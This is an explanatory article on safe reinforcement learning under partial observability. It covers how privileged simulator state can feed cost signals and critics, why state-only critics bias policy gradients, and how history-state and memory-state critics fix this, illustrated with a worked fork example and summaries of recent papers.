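# Training safe policies with cost signals from simulator state they will never see

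## What is a privileged cost signal, and where does it enter training?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy tries actions, a program scores each outcome with a number called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make actions with better outcomes more likely. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe events such as collisions, and sets a limit on the policy's average cost. Early attempts go badly, so engineers mostly run them in a simulator. The simulator stores the full state of the simulated world, including where each obstacle stands, how slippery the floor is, and which forces act on each joint. The robot that later runs the policy has only a camera or a ring of range readings, plus a memory of what came before.

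A privileged cost signal is a training signal about cost that engineers derive from privileged information. Privileged information is any part of the simulator's true state that training uses and the deployed policy lacks. The true state is everything the simulator stores about the situation, including what the policy's sensors miss. A privileged cost signal might be a penalty based on the exact distance to a hazard, or a collision forecast from a network that takes the hazard's position as input. Engineers can use the true state at several points in training, and some are much safer than others.

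### The constrained POMDP

The usual formal model is the constrained partially observable Markov decision process, or constrained POMDP. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, give a clean version. At step t the world is in a true state sₜ. The policy receives an observation oₜ, whose probabilities depend on sₜ, and picks an action aₜ. The simulator then pays a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), charges a cost c(sₜ, aₜ) and moves to the next state. The policy's only input is the history, meaning all its observations and actions so far in the episode. The problem is to

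maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

over all policies that turn histories into action probabilities. Here d is the cost limit, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards and costs count for less. Cost depends on the true state while the policy depends on the history, and most of the trouble with privileged training starts from that mismatch.

From the history one can work out the belief, the probability of each true state given everything the policy has observed and done. Bayes' rule updates it one step at a time. After action a and observation o,

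b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where T is the chance of moving from s to s′ and Z is the chance of observing o on arrival. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate this with a rover in a cave. Tunnel A has rocks with probability 0.5, and the rover's sensor reads the terrain correctly 80% of the time. A reading of "rocky" moves the belief to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. If driving over rocks costs 10, the expected cost of tunnel A is now 8. In general the expected cost of an action at a belief is the average of c(s, a) over the true states, with the belief as the weights.

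An optimal policy may need the entire history, since an old observation can still bear on where a hazard is now. This makes exact planning intractable in general, so practical policies use a recurrent memory or a window of recent observations. Zaccaria and colleagues use a window and show that its error shrinks geometrically as the window grows, provided that old observations lose their influence on the belief fast enough. In some problems, called decodable, the history determines the true state exactly or nearly, and privileged information does far less harm.

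### A fork with a hidden hazard

A small example shows most of what can go wrong. A robot reaches a fork where a hazard lies in either the left or the right lane, each with probability 1/2, and its sensors do not show which. Taking either lane gives a reward of 10, but entering the hazardous one incurs a cost of 1. A detour gives a reward of 6 and incurs no cost. In one version, the robot can also inspect first, which reduces the reward by 1 and reveals which lane has the hazard. The limit on expected cost is 0.1, so the robot may enter the hazard in at most one episode out of ten on average. Rewards and costs are not discounted.

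| Choice | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a lane | 10 | 0.5 |
| Take the detour | 6 | 0 |
| Inspect, then take the clear lane | 9 | 0 |

Without inspection, a policy that takes a lane with probability p and the detour otherwise has an expected cost of 0.5p, so the limit caps p at 0.2. Its expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, which grows with p, so the best deployable policy takes a lane 20% of the time and the detour 80%. Its expected reward is 6.8, and its expected cost equals the limit.

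When inspection is available, it replaces the detour, because it also has zero cost and earns 9. If the policy guesses with probability q and inspects otherwise, it earns 10q + 9(1 − q) = 9 + q at a cost of 0.5q. The cost limit again allows q to be at most 0.2, so the best policy inspects 80% of the time, guesses 20% of the time, and earns 9.2. Inspecting every time earns 9 at zero cost. The clairvoyant value, which assumes that the true state is known at each choice, is 10 at zero cost, and no deployable policy reaches it.

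Both optimal policies under the 0.1 limit are randomized. Ho and colleagues point out that an ordinary POMDP always has an optimal policy without randomness, while a constrained one may not. They also think the resulting behaviour is often bad. In the 20% of episodes where the robot guesses, its expected cost is 0.5, five times the limit, and the policy is acceptable only because the other 80% of episodes bring the average within the limit. In the cave, with a limit of 5, the optimal plan sends the rover into tunnel A even after the "rocky" reading has raised the expected cost to 8, because the opposite reading is equally likely and lowers it to 2. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and propose applying the limit again at every history the policy can reach. Under that rule, the fork's answers become 9 with inspection and 6 without. The right rule depends on what the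 limit represents. An average seems fine for a fleet's repair budget but hard to defend for injuries to people in front of the robot. Most work on privileged training uses the average.

### Turning the limit into a price

Training programs often fold the constraint into the objective with a weight λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ (V_c(π) − d),

where V_r and V_c are the expected totals of reward and cost under policy π. The optimiser changes the policy to raise L. Every so often the program also measures the policy's average cost over a batch of episodes and updates the weight:

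λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − limit)),

with η a step size. Cost over the limit makes cost more expensive, and cost under the limit makes it cheaper, down to a floor of zero. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, a method for training camera-guided robots under a cost limit, use this rule together with an extra penalty on the square of the overshoot.

The fork without inspection illustrates the rule. For a given λ, a lane is worth 10 − 0.5λ and the detour 6, so the two tie at λ = 8. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 1, and the policy always switches at once to whichever option is worth more. At first it always takes a lane. The measured cost is 0.5, so λ rises by 0.4 per update and reaches 8 after twenty updates. From then on, each round of lane-taking raises λ by 0.4 and each round of detours lowers it by 0.1, so the policy spends four rounds on the detour for every round in a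 lane. This gives the same 20/80 mix, but only as an average over rounds. In any single round, the policy either incurs five times the allowed cost or uses none of it. Real training changes the policy gradually, which softens these swings, but the guarantee that Zaccaria and colleagues prove also bounds only average violation and average lost reward.

The value at which the multiplier settles also measures how much reward a slightly looser limit would add per unit of extra cost. Without inspection, it is 8. With inspection, guessing and inspecting tie at λ = 2, because inspecting avoids the hazard with a smaller loss of reward than the detour. For their windowed version of the problem, Zaccaria and colleagues prove that penalizing cost with the multiplier gives the same optimal value as enforcing the constraint, provided some policy stays strictly under the limit, which the detour does at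 the fork.

### The true state in the cost number

The simplest way to use the true state is to compute the cost from it. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a suite of simulated robot tasks with costs. Many of the tasks contain hazards, which are patches of floor that incur a cost when the robot enters them. Safety-Gymnasium computes this cost from the true distance between the robot and the hazard's centre. If the distance is no more than the hazard's size, the cost is a constant times (size − distance), so it is zero at the rim and largest at the centre. The robot does not observe this distance directly. In the navigation task described in Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, it gets sixteen range readings for hazards, out to a maximum distance of 3, and similar readings for the goal and for vases. Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* notes that such observations give only local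 information about the environment.

How much the sensors hide varies between tasks. At the easier of the two levels with hazards, the simulator places objects within a square 3 units on a side, so a sensor range of 3 covers most of the layout and hides little about the hazards. Cameras hide more, and benchmarks have been moving towards them. Ji and colleagues added camera-only tasks, and *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) is a benchmark built around vision. Huang and colleagues give their robots a 64 × 64 pixel image from an onboard camera and no other information about the surroundings, but the cost is still computed from exact positions. The most extreme case is the hardest level of *FadingEasy*, a memory task in Safety-Gymnasium, where the goal and the hazards fade to full transparency over 150 steps. The hazards still produce cost after they vanish, and they reappear only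 when a new episode starts or when the robot has just incurred a cost.

This use is so routine that researchers rarely think of it as privileged. Huang and colleagues list three uses of privileged information in their method, but the cost number is not among them. Ji and colleagues even formulate their problem as fully observed, with a policy that takes the state as input.

Computing cost from the true state is reasonable because the constrained POMDP defines cost as a function of that state, and the designer wants the limit to hold for true cost. At the fork, a policy that goes left incurs a cost of 1 in half of the episodes and 0 in the other half. The average, 0.5, is exactly the expected cost under the policy's belief, so the signal is noisy from the policy's side but correct on average. A cost based on the camera image would be worse, since a robot could back into a hazard outside the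 frame without incurring any cost. But the policy cannot use the exact cost to work out which lane to avoid next time.

### The critic

Many of these methods have an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second network that estimates how much reward or, in the case of a cost critic, how much cost the current policy will collect from here on. The training program uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The robot doesn't need the cost critic after training, so engineers can give the critic any data the simulator stores without adding sensors to the robot.

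In robot learning, this idea goes back to *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017). They credit earlier work on teams of agents with giving the actor and critic different inputs. Their actor received camera images, with depth in the harder tasks, and their critic received the full simulator state. They argued that a critic learns much faster from a handful of exact numbers than from pixels, and that a better critic gives the actor better updates. The method beat symmetric training on simulated reaching and picking tasks. Combined with random variation of textures, lighting and camera position, it also trained policies to pick and push blocks on a real arm without any real-world training data. Asymmetric actor-critic is now the name for any training in which the critic receives privileged information and the policy does not.

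Pinto and colleagues trained on reward alone, with no cost limit. In their simplest task, the actor's input was missing little of the state, which was the position and velocity of a dot. The image showed the position, and the actor set the velocity itself, so it could act on a single frame. The critic's advantage was getting this information in a convenient form. The fork differs because the critic would have a fact that no image processing could recover.

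Current walking robots involve a mixture of the two. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, train a four-legged robot to walk over rough ground, stairs and slopes without seeing any of it. The policy receives 48 numbers:

- the body's linear and angular velocity, and the direction of gravity
- the commanded velocities
- joint positions and joint velocities
- the previous action

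The training program adds noise to all of these except the commands and the previous action. The critic receives 353 numbers. They include a noise-free copy of the policy's 48, and the other 305 are things the policy never gets:

- the forces and torques on the body
- the friction of the ground
- which feet are touching it
- a height map of the terrain around the robot, 2 metres by 3 at a resolution of 15 centimetres, which accounts for most of the 305

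A policy with memory could reconstruct some of this. A foot that stops short has probably landed, for example, but the policy has no such evidence for the height of a step that no foot has touched yet. The critic here is a reward critic, since Bjelonic and colleagues penalize collisions in the reward and set no separate limit, but a cost critic for the same robot could take the same inputs. *Around the World* (Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong, 2026) provides a newer example on a much smaller robot, a 270-gram quadruped. Its critic gets 22 extra channels covering the body's motion and height, outside disturbances, noise-free joint velocities and mass properties. The policy gets no joint-velocity reading but can infer joint velocity from a three-frame history of joint angles.

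Critics also differ in their inputs. A state critic takes only the true state, a history critic only the history, and a history-state critic both. A state critic can bias the policy's updates. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) compares these designs with a critic that gets a chosen privileged signal in place of the full state. In its results, more privileged information was not always better, even though the critic is used only during training. On the benchmark task Shopping-5, the policy learned faster with the partly informed critic than with the history-state critic and reached a similar final return. On a set of memory tasks, the partly informed critic beat both critics that received the full state.

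### Teachers, representations and predictors

Engineers can also give the true state to a policy. They first train a teacher that acts on privileged information, then train a student, the policy they mean to deploy, to match the teacher's actions or action probabilities from the history alone. This second step is called distillation. In the graduate lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) warns that the information boundary must be explicit, so that the student's input doesn't include a contact label or terrain map that the robot will not have. Lee adds that exact imitation may be impossible when the teacher relies on a fact that the history does not reveal. The imitation gap is the difference between the teacher's behaviour and the best copy the student's observations allow. The fork example has this gap because the teacher takes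 the clear lane and the student cannot tell which lane is clear.

In plain distillation, the student gets no cost signal. It learns about hazards only from the teacher's choice of actions, which doesn't show how bad the alternatives were or how much depended on knowing the true state. Lee mentions that engineers may then fine-tune the student on the task reward, and they could include the cost at that stage.

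The last route is through what the networks learn to represent and predict. Huang and colleagues use world models, networks that learn to predict what happens next, so that the actor can practise on imagined sequences. No simulator computes the cost of collisions in these sequences, so a learned cost predictor has to estimate it. The predictor estimates the cost of the present step, while a cost critic estimates the total still to come. Huang and colleagues argue that accurate prediction from camera images is infeasible because the images leave out too much, so they give the predictor privileged information during training, as they do the critics. They also train two world models side by side, one on the camera images and one on privileged data such as relative hazard positions, velocities and the goal location. An additional loss pulls the camera model's internal summary towards one that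 draws on both sources.

At deployment, Huang and colleagues keep only the camera model and the actor, so the predictor and the critics can affect the robot only through the actor they helped to train. The actor still acts on the camera model's summary at every step. The extra training may teach the camera model to infer the hazard's position if the images so far contain enough information to do so. Otherwise, the summary can at best encode how likely each position is.

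## When does a cost critic that sees the true state give correct policy updates?

A cost critic that receives the true state gives correct policy updates, on average, if it also receives what the policy bases its actions on, which is either the history or the policy's memory of it. A critic that receives only the true state generally gives wrong updates. This error matters most when a robot has to look for a hazard before acting, because the simulator's state often doesn't record whether the robot has looked. Researchers proved these results for reward, so the first step is to check that they hold for cost.

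### From reward to cost

To lower a policy's expected cost, a training program needs the gradient of that cost, which is the direction in which it rises fastest as the policy's parameters change. The policy gradient theorem gives this as

∇V_c = E[Σₜ γᵗ Q_c(hₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)].

Here hₜ is the history at step t, and Q_c(h, a) is the expected cost from then on if the agent takes action a after history h and then follows the policy π. The factor ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more likely after h.

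The term λd doesn't depend on the policy, so the gradient of the Lagrangian V_r − λ(V_c − d) is ∇V_r − λ∇V_c. The reward theorems below allow any bounded function of state and action as the reward, so they also apply to the cost. If the reward and cost gradients are both correct, so is the gradient of the Lagrangian. This still holds with the squared penalty that Huang and colleagues add, which contributes another multiple of ∇V_c. Any error in the cost gradient is multiplied by λ. At the fork without inspection, λ settles at 8, so such an error counts eight times as much as an equal error in the reward gradient.

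The program doesn't know Q_c and has to estimate it. A common estimate is the temporal-difference error,

δ = c(s, a) + γV(next step) − V(current step),

where V is the critic's forecast of future cost. The last term is only a baseline. It may depend on the true state without biasing the gradient, because the policy picks its action without seeing that state, and the parameter changes for the different actions cancel when weighted by their probabilities. The forecast for the next step is different. It stands in for costs that the robot has not yet incurred, so an error there can change which actions look dangerous.

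### Why the state alone is not enough

In *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Baisero and Amato (2022) found that the state critic Pinto and colleagues had made popular has two faults when the policy acts on a history.

The first problem is that V(s) generally has no definite value. Future cost depends on the policy's actions, which the state doesn't determine. Computing the probability of an action in state s would mean averaging over histories of every length that could have led there. That average requires a probability distribution over those histories, and none exists, because a three-step history and a thirty-step history belong to different moments in the episode. A network trained as a state critic still outputs numbers, but its target changes with the histories in the latest batches. Adding the time step to the critic's input makes the value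 definite, but Baisero and Amato leave open whether it also makes the value unbiased.

The second fault remains even when V(s) is well defined. If two histories leave the same belief about the true state but the policy acts differently after them, their expected future costs will generally differ. Averaging V(s) over the belief gives the same number for both histories, so when the costs differ, it is wrong for at least one. Such pairs are common. For example, a robot that turns left four times and one that turns right four times have seen the same room in a different order, and a recurrent network may well respond differently to the two.

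A state critic can also be biased when the policy has no memory. In one of Baisero and Amato's examples, the state is either GOOD or BAD and never changes. GOOD always produces the observation "good", and BAD produces "good" or "bad" with equal probability. The policy copies its latest observation and earns 1 whenever it answers "good". After a first "good", the belief in GOOD is 2/3, and the policy is certain to earn 1 on this step. The state critic's value, averaged over this belief, is 1/6 too low, whatever the discount factor. Its value for BAD includes only a 1/2 chance of answering "good" on this step, although the policy has already observed "good". Since the belief in BAD is 1/3, the shortfall is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The bias can occur even when an episode consists of a single decision, as an example in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*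 (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows.

A state critic gives correct policy updates when each observation corresponds to exactly one state and the policy acts on the current observation. Baisero and Amato point out that Pinto and colleagues' robot tasks were close to meeting these conditions. A state critic is also less risky in decodable problems, but the policy must still act the same way after all histories that lead to the same state.

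### The fork with a state critic

Suppose the robot decides whether to inspect before it reaches the fork. It currently inspects in half of its episodes and then takes the clear lane. In the other half, it skips the inspection and guesses a lane. The simulator's state includes the positions of the robot and the hazard, but not whether the robot has inspected.

| Expected future cost at the fork | After inspecting | After skipping |
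|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 0.5 |
| State critic | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| History critic | 0 | 0.5 |
| History-state critic | 0 | 0.5 |

The state critic receives the same input in both columns, so the best it can learn is their average, 0.25. Its forecast before the decision to inspect is also 0.25. The temporal-difference error for inspecting is therefore 0 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and the error for skipping is also 0, so inspection gets no credit for the risk it removes. The correct values are −0.25 for inspecting and +0.25 for skipping. The critic's errors are 0 even if skipping takes as long as inspecting, so adding the time step to its input would not help.

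Adjusting the multiplier λ can't fix this. Inspecting lowers the reward by 1, and with state critics for both reward and cost, that is the only difference between inspecting and skipping that reaches the policy, so training treats inspection as worse by 1 at every value of λ. With correct values, inspection would beat guessing once λ passed 2. With the state critics, the policy stops inspecting, the cost stays high, and λ rises to 8, where the detour becomes as good as a guess. The policy ends up with the best mix available without inspection, which meets the limit but gets a reward of 6.8 instead of the 9.2 that was possible.

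If there were no detour, the policy would guess in every episode at a cost of 0.5, five times the limit, and λ would rise forever with no effect.

An engineer could fix this example by adding a flag to the state that records whether the robot has inspected. But in a realistic task, nobody can list in advance every such fact about the past that will affect the policy.

### Adding the history removes the bias

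A history-state critic estimates V_c(h, s), the expected future cost given both the history and the true state. The state determines how the world will respond, and the history determines how the policy will act. Averaged over the belief, this value equals the history value that the policy gradient needs:

V_c(h) = E[Σₖ γᵏcₖ | h] = E_{s|h}[ E[Σₖ γᵏcₖ | h, s] ] = E_{s|h}[V_c(h, s)].

The middle step uses the law of total expectation, which lets us average within each possible state first and then across states. The same law gives Q_c(h, a) = E_{s|h}[Q_c(h, s, a)].

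Now put Q_c(h, s, a) into the policy gradient in place of Q_c(h, a). For a given history and action, ∇ log π(a | h) is the same whatever the true state is, so only Q_c needs averaging over states:

E[Q_c(h, s, a) ∇ log π(a | h)] = E_{h,a}[ E_{s|h,a}[Q_c(h, s, a)] ∇ log π(a | h) ].

Because the policy chose a from h alone, a adds no information about the state, and the distribution of s given h and a is the belief. The inner average is therefore Q_c(h, a), and the two gradients are equal. Baisero and Amato call this the asymmetric policy gradient theorem. The proof would fail if the policy had any access to s other than through h, since its actions would then be correlated with the hidden hazard even given h.

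If the policy goes left at the fork without inspecting, the history-state critic gives a cost of 1 when the hazard is on the left and 0 otherwise. Each value is correct for its episode, and they average to 0.5, the expected cost of a guess. Updates from single episodes change the policy in different directions, but because the policy can't tell the episodes apart, their net effect is the average update.

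The averaging has to come before any choice between actions. A program that picked the lane with the lowest cost for each true state and then averaged would get 0, which is the clairvoyant value. The averaging also has to come before any comparison of the critic's output with the cost limit. In half of the episodes the critic correctly gives the left lane a cost of 0, but the policy that takes it still runs a risk of 0.5.

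The proof also assumes exact values, but a real critic is a network whose estimates contain errors. Even a correct gradient credits inspection only for what the current policy does with the result. If the policy still guesses after inspecting, its true cost is still 0.5, so inspecting has no benefit yet. The policy has to use the result by chance before the critic can reward inspecting.

### Heaven-Hell and seven other tasks

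Baisero and Amato tested the three critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs per setting. All versions used advantage actor-critic, each with the best hyperparameters found for it in a search. Two more versions saw only recent actions and observations, one the last two and the other the last four. Both did badly on most tasks, which confirms that the tasks require memory.

Two of the tasks are versions of Heaven-Hell, which closely resembles the fork with inspection. The agent moves through corridors with three dead ends. One is heaven, which gives a reward of 1, another is hell, which gives −1, and the third has a priest. The agent can observe which dead end is heaven only when it is at the priest. To solve the task, it has to visit the priest, walk back to the fork and choose. Only the agent trained with the history-state critic learned to do this, in both the smaller and the larger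 layout.

The state critic was competitive only on Car-Flag. It failed completely on both Heaven-Hell tasks and both Memory-Four-Rooms tasks, converged slowly to inferior behaviour on the two Shopping tasks, and collapsed partway through training on Cleaner. The history-state critic matched the better of the other two critics on four tasks and beat both on the other four.

The critics' values in the larger Heaven-Hell layout fit the explanation. Baisero and Amato tracked them for an agent at the fork, with heaven on the left or right, before and after a visit to the priest. The state critic gave the same value both times, while the history-state critic gave a higher value after the visit. That increase is partly a result of successful learning as well as a cause of it, because the visit raises the true value only for a policy that has learned to use what the priest reveals.

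None of these tasks had a separate cost or a cost limit, so the results support the claim about critics but don't show whether a policy stays within a limit.

### Why the state helps at all

Baisero and Amato argue that the true state gives the policy's updates no information that the history lacks, so missing information does not explain why the history critic, which is also unbiased, failed on Heaven-Hell. The correct gradient requires V(h), and no other value is more informative for that purpose. They add that the critic's average would be the same if one replaced the true state with another state drawn at random from the belief. At the fork, for example, one could choose the hazard's lane by coin toss without changing the average.

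They conjecture instead that the state works as a feature. A history critic has to turn a long sequence of observations into a useful summary to make predictions. The belief would be an excellent summary, and the true state is a random sample from it. Seeing the state would therefore make this hard problem easier to learn without changing its correct answer.

Seeing the true state can make learning less noisy, even though it tells the policy nothing new. If a policy always goes left without inspecting, a critic that sees both the history and the true state predicts each episode's cost exactly, so the temporal-difference error is zero. If the critic sees a coin toss instead of the true state, its prediction is wrong in half of the episodes. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* gives the general result that the spread of future returns is, on average, no larger when the critic has a privileged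 signal as well as the history.

The same paper proves that the policy gradient stays unbiased if the critic receives the history and any signal that depends on the true state, even if that signal is not the full state. The proof is the one above with the signal in place of s. For example, the signal could be just the distance to the nearest hazard, or the action a privileged teacher would take. The policy would not have to imitate that teacher.

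Since every such signal is allowed, engineers need a way to choose among them. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* proposes two tests. The first runs before training and checks whether the signal still correlates with future return after a model has removed what the history and action predict. The second trains one critic with the signal and one without, then compares their prediction errors. In a synthetic problem with five state features, a critic that received four of them scored 123,000 on total return during training, against 119,000 with all five and 106,000 with no privileged signal. The standard deviations over ten runs were around 16,000 to 18,000, so the ranking is suggestive at best. For a cost critic, the tests should use future cost instead of return, because a hazard's position may be of little use for predicting reward even when it predicts cost almost completely.

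### Reusing the policy's memory

A history-state critic usually needs its own recurrent network to summarise the history, in addition to the policy's. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero et al., 2026) proves that this second network is unnecessary. Its critic takes the true state s and the policy's memory z, the summary that the policy uses to pick actions.

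The next action depends on the past only through the memory z, and the next state depends only on the current state s and that action. The next observation depends on the next state, and the next memory depends on z, the action and the new observation. So s and z together fix the probabilities of everything that follows. The value given s and z therefore equals the value given s and the full history, and the gradient remains unbiased when the critic uses z instead of the full history.

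This works even if the policy's memory is poor. If the memory at the fork doesn't retain the inspection result, the policy will guess, and a critic that receives the same memory will correctly predict a cost of 0.5. The argument fails if the critic doesn't receive the true state, because two histories can produce the same memory but end in different states. Louette and colleagues also stop the critic's training from changing the memory, so only the policy's updates shape it.

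The method was tested on a simulated chase between two small quadrotors. The pursuer uses a low-resolution onboard camera and has ten seconds to come within 20 centimetres of an evader that follows one of four scripted behaviours. The critic also gets 64 numbers describing both drones and which script the evader is using. One arena is open, and the other has a gapped wall that the evader can hide behind. Each critic had 20 training runs per arena.

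The memory-state critic reached at least the same final return as the history-state critic in both arenas, and did so faster. It did slightly better than the state critic in the walled arena and equally well in the open one. Louette and colleagues explain that the state critic's bias matters only to the extent that different histories lead to the same state and then to different behaviour. This rarely happens in the open arena, and a state critic is simpler to train.

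One result fits their account poorly. The fourth critic, which received the state, the current observation and the previous action, failed to learn in either arena. They take this as evidence that the memory is essential, but the state critic learned well without one. Something else must have caused the fourth critic to fail, perhaps the difficulty of training it on images.

The walled arena also shows that an unbiased critic guarantees little about safety. With every critic that learned the task, the pursuer hit the wall in roughly 35 to 40% of episodes. The reward penalized collisions, but nothing limited how many could occur.

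*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) pairs the state with the policy's memory in the same way, for robots that have to move to see. During training, its critics can receive readings from sensors that the deployed policy lacks. The policy learns by copying past actions, with more weight on those the critic rates highly. The averaging proof above doesn't cover these weights because they are exponential in the critic's rating. The paper instead derives its rule from a constrained policy-improvement problem.

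### What happens when the critic's history is incomplete

A critic without the true state is unbiased if it receives the full history. In practice it receives a summary or a short window of that history, so different situations can produce the same input, which is called aliasing.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) gives an example in which the latest observation is all an optimal policy needs, but is not enough for a critic that receives nothing else. One door leads to a treasure and another to a tiger. The agent can see which door it faces, but both rooms are dark, and it stays forever in the one it enters. The treasure room gives a reward of 1 per step. Suppose the policy always enters, the memory holds only the latest observation, and the discount factor is 0.9. The true value is then 9 at the treasure door and 0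 at the tiger's. A critic that receives only the memory and looks one step ahead gives 4.5 to both, because both doors lead to the observation "dark".

Lambrechts and colleagues then derive upper bounds on the critic's error after a finite amount of training, for critics that are linear in fixed features. With the true state, the bound has three parts, which come from limited training, from the limits of the features, and from a mismatch between the situations where the program updates the critic and those where it uses its forecasts. Without the true state there is a fourth part for aliasing, proportional to

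E[Σₖ γᵏᵐ ‖b̂ₖₘ − bₖₘ‖].

Here b is the belief given the full history, b̂ is the belief given only the memory, and m is the number of real steps the program adds up before it uses the critic's forecast. More training doesn't shrink this part, but giving the critic the true state along with the memory removes it.

Even in this analysis, a critic that sees the true state may leave a larger fitting error than one that doesn't. The algorithm fits the critic's ratings of actions using features that depend only on the policy's memory. At the fork, whether going left is better or worse than average depends on the hazard's lane, and those features can't capture this difference. The analysis also compares only upper bounds, and it assumes the memory's update rule doesn't change during training, so it explains why privileged critics can help but doesn't predict how much.

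*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) gives exact numbers for one small control problem. The controller observes and steers one quantity, while a second, hidden quantity keeps disturbing it. The cost is a running penalty on deviation and effort, with no limit. The best controller without memory has a cost only 10.4% higher than the ideal one, but learning with a critic that receives only the observed quantity leads to a controller 35% worse than the best memoryless one. This critic can't attribute the persistent disturbance to the hidden quantity, so it makes the value curve far too steep, with a curvature of 16.7 instead of 1.11.

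In six runs that started at the best memoryless controller, learning moved away from it every time. A critic that sees the full state gives the true gradient here, and learning with it stays at the optimum. This is consistent with the state critic's failure in the fork, because Gözel's controller acts only on the observed quantity, so the state includes everything the policy acts on.

Gözel's remedy, looking further ahead before relying on the critic, also works at the fork. If the program adds up the real costs until the robot has left the fork, inspecting leads to a cost of 0, and subtracting the state critic's baseline of 0.25 gives the correct figure of −0.25. The drawback is noise, since real costs vary more between episodes than forecasts do. Looking further ahead may also help explain why the state critic did so well in the drone chase. Louette and colleagues used an algorithm that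 gives substantial weight to real rewards over many steps, while the method Baisero and Amato tested looked only one step ahead.

### How many episodes it takes

Training with an unbiased gradient can still take an impractical number of episodes. Cai and colleagues study problems in which different beliefs about the state always lead to measurably different observations. The plain history-state method does only a modest amount of computation per episode, so if finding a good policy for these problems takes a huge amount of computation, the method also needs a huge number of episodes. This argument does not establish how much computation the problems require.

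Their improved method loosens the link by doing more computation between episodes. It first learns an approximate belief b(z) from simulator states, where z is now a window of recent observations and actions. It then updates the policy at every possible window at once:

new π(a | z) ∝ old π(a | z) · exp(η E_{s∼b(z)}[Q(z, s, a)]).

For a constrained problem, Q would be Q_r − λQ_c. The plain method averages over hidden states by sampling many episodes, while this update calculates the average directly. At the fork, it would average the costs of 0 and 1 to get 0.5 in a single step. Cai and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of episodes, one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, is enough for their class of problems, but their bound on the computation grows faster than any polynomial.

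The fork falls outside that class because, before the inspection, the observations are the same whichever lane has the hazard. A weaker guarantee still applies, which compares the learned policy with the best policy that uses the same window and adds a penalty for errors in the belief. The experiments used only two or three hidden states and episodes of five or ten steps. The belief-weighted method earned the highest reward in randomly generated problems of this size, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that scaling it up would take considerable engineering.

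### A biased critic and a wrong cost measurement

The critic influences which actions the policy moves towards, while the multiplier λ responds to the measured average cost. Measuring that cost doesn't require a critic, so the collision count can be accurate even when the critic is biased. At the fork, λ kept responding to the true cost while the policy updates gave inspection no credit.

Comparing the critic's forecasts with outcomes separately for episodes with and without an inspection can expose the problem. Comparing only the averages would not, because the critic gets the average right but divides it wrongly between the two histories. When the robot inspects half the time, the state critic's average forecast and the measured cost are both 0.25. Another warning sign is a multiplier that keeps rising while the cost stays flat, though a limit that no policy can meet would produce the same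 pattern.

The opposite failure occurs when the critic is good but the cost measurement is wrong. Suppose the program computes cost from a camera that misses half of the collisions. At the fork without inspection, the policy could then take a lane 40% of the time before the measured cost reached the limit of 0.1, when the true cost would be 0.2. Changing the critic's inputs would not help, because the critic would still be learning to predict the wrong number. PIGDreamer could have a similar error because it uses a learned cost predictor.

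Even an accurate measurement is noisy. At a true cost of 0.1 per episode, an average over 100 episodes has a standard deviation of 0.03, but this noise averages out over many multiplier updates. Rare events are harder to measure. If the limit is one collision per thousand episodes and the policy is exactly at that limit, about 90% of 100-episode batches will contain no collision. The multiplier falls slightly after each of those batches, then jumps when a collision occurs. A privileged critic can make individual policy updates less noisy, but measuring the policy's cost still requires running enough episodes.

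## Do privileged critics make constrained policies safer in experiments?

Experiments so far give little evidence that a privileged cost critic alone makes a policy safer. The main study, PIGDreamer by Huang and colleagues, combines privileged information with a cost limit. The full method earns far more reward than its unprivileged counterpart at about the same average cost, but in the paper's ablation the privileged critics account for little of the improvement. Few other studies of constrained policies vary the cost critic's inputs, and the strongest results for privileged critics come from tasks with no cost limit.

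The meaning of "safer" is unclear here because the multiplier pushes every method's cost towards the same limit. At the fork with inspection, for example, replacing the state critics with correct ones would raise the reward from 6.8 to 9.2 and leave the cost at the limit. So a critic can be better because it raises reward at equal cost, and a cost far below the limit may only mean that the policy is too cautious.

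### How PIGDreamer trains a policy

PIGDreamer builds on DreamerV3, a general-purpose world-model method. Training with its two world models, one for camera images and one for privileged data, goes roughly as follows:

1. Each model predicts its next internal state from its previous state and the last action, then corrects the prediction with new data. The camera model uses the image and arrives at a state s⁻. The privileged model uses the privileged data and arrives at s⁺.
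2. An extra network corrects the camera model's prediction with both the image and the privileged data. The result is an "oracle" state s*, which exists only during training.
3. An alignment loss pulls s⁻ and s* together.
4. A decoder has to reconstruct the image and the privileged data from s*, and two predictors learn to output the reward and cost of the current step.
5. Starting from recorded situations, the actor picks actions from s⁻ alone. Both models imagine the consequences for 15 steps, and the predictors supply the rewards and costs.
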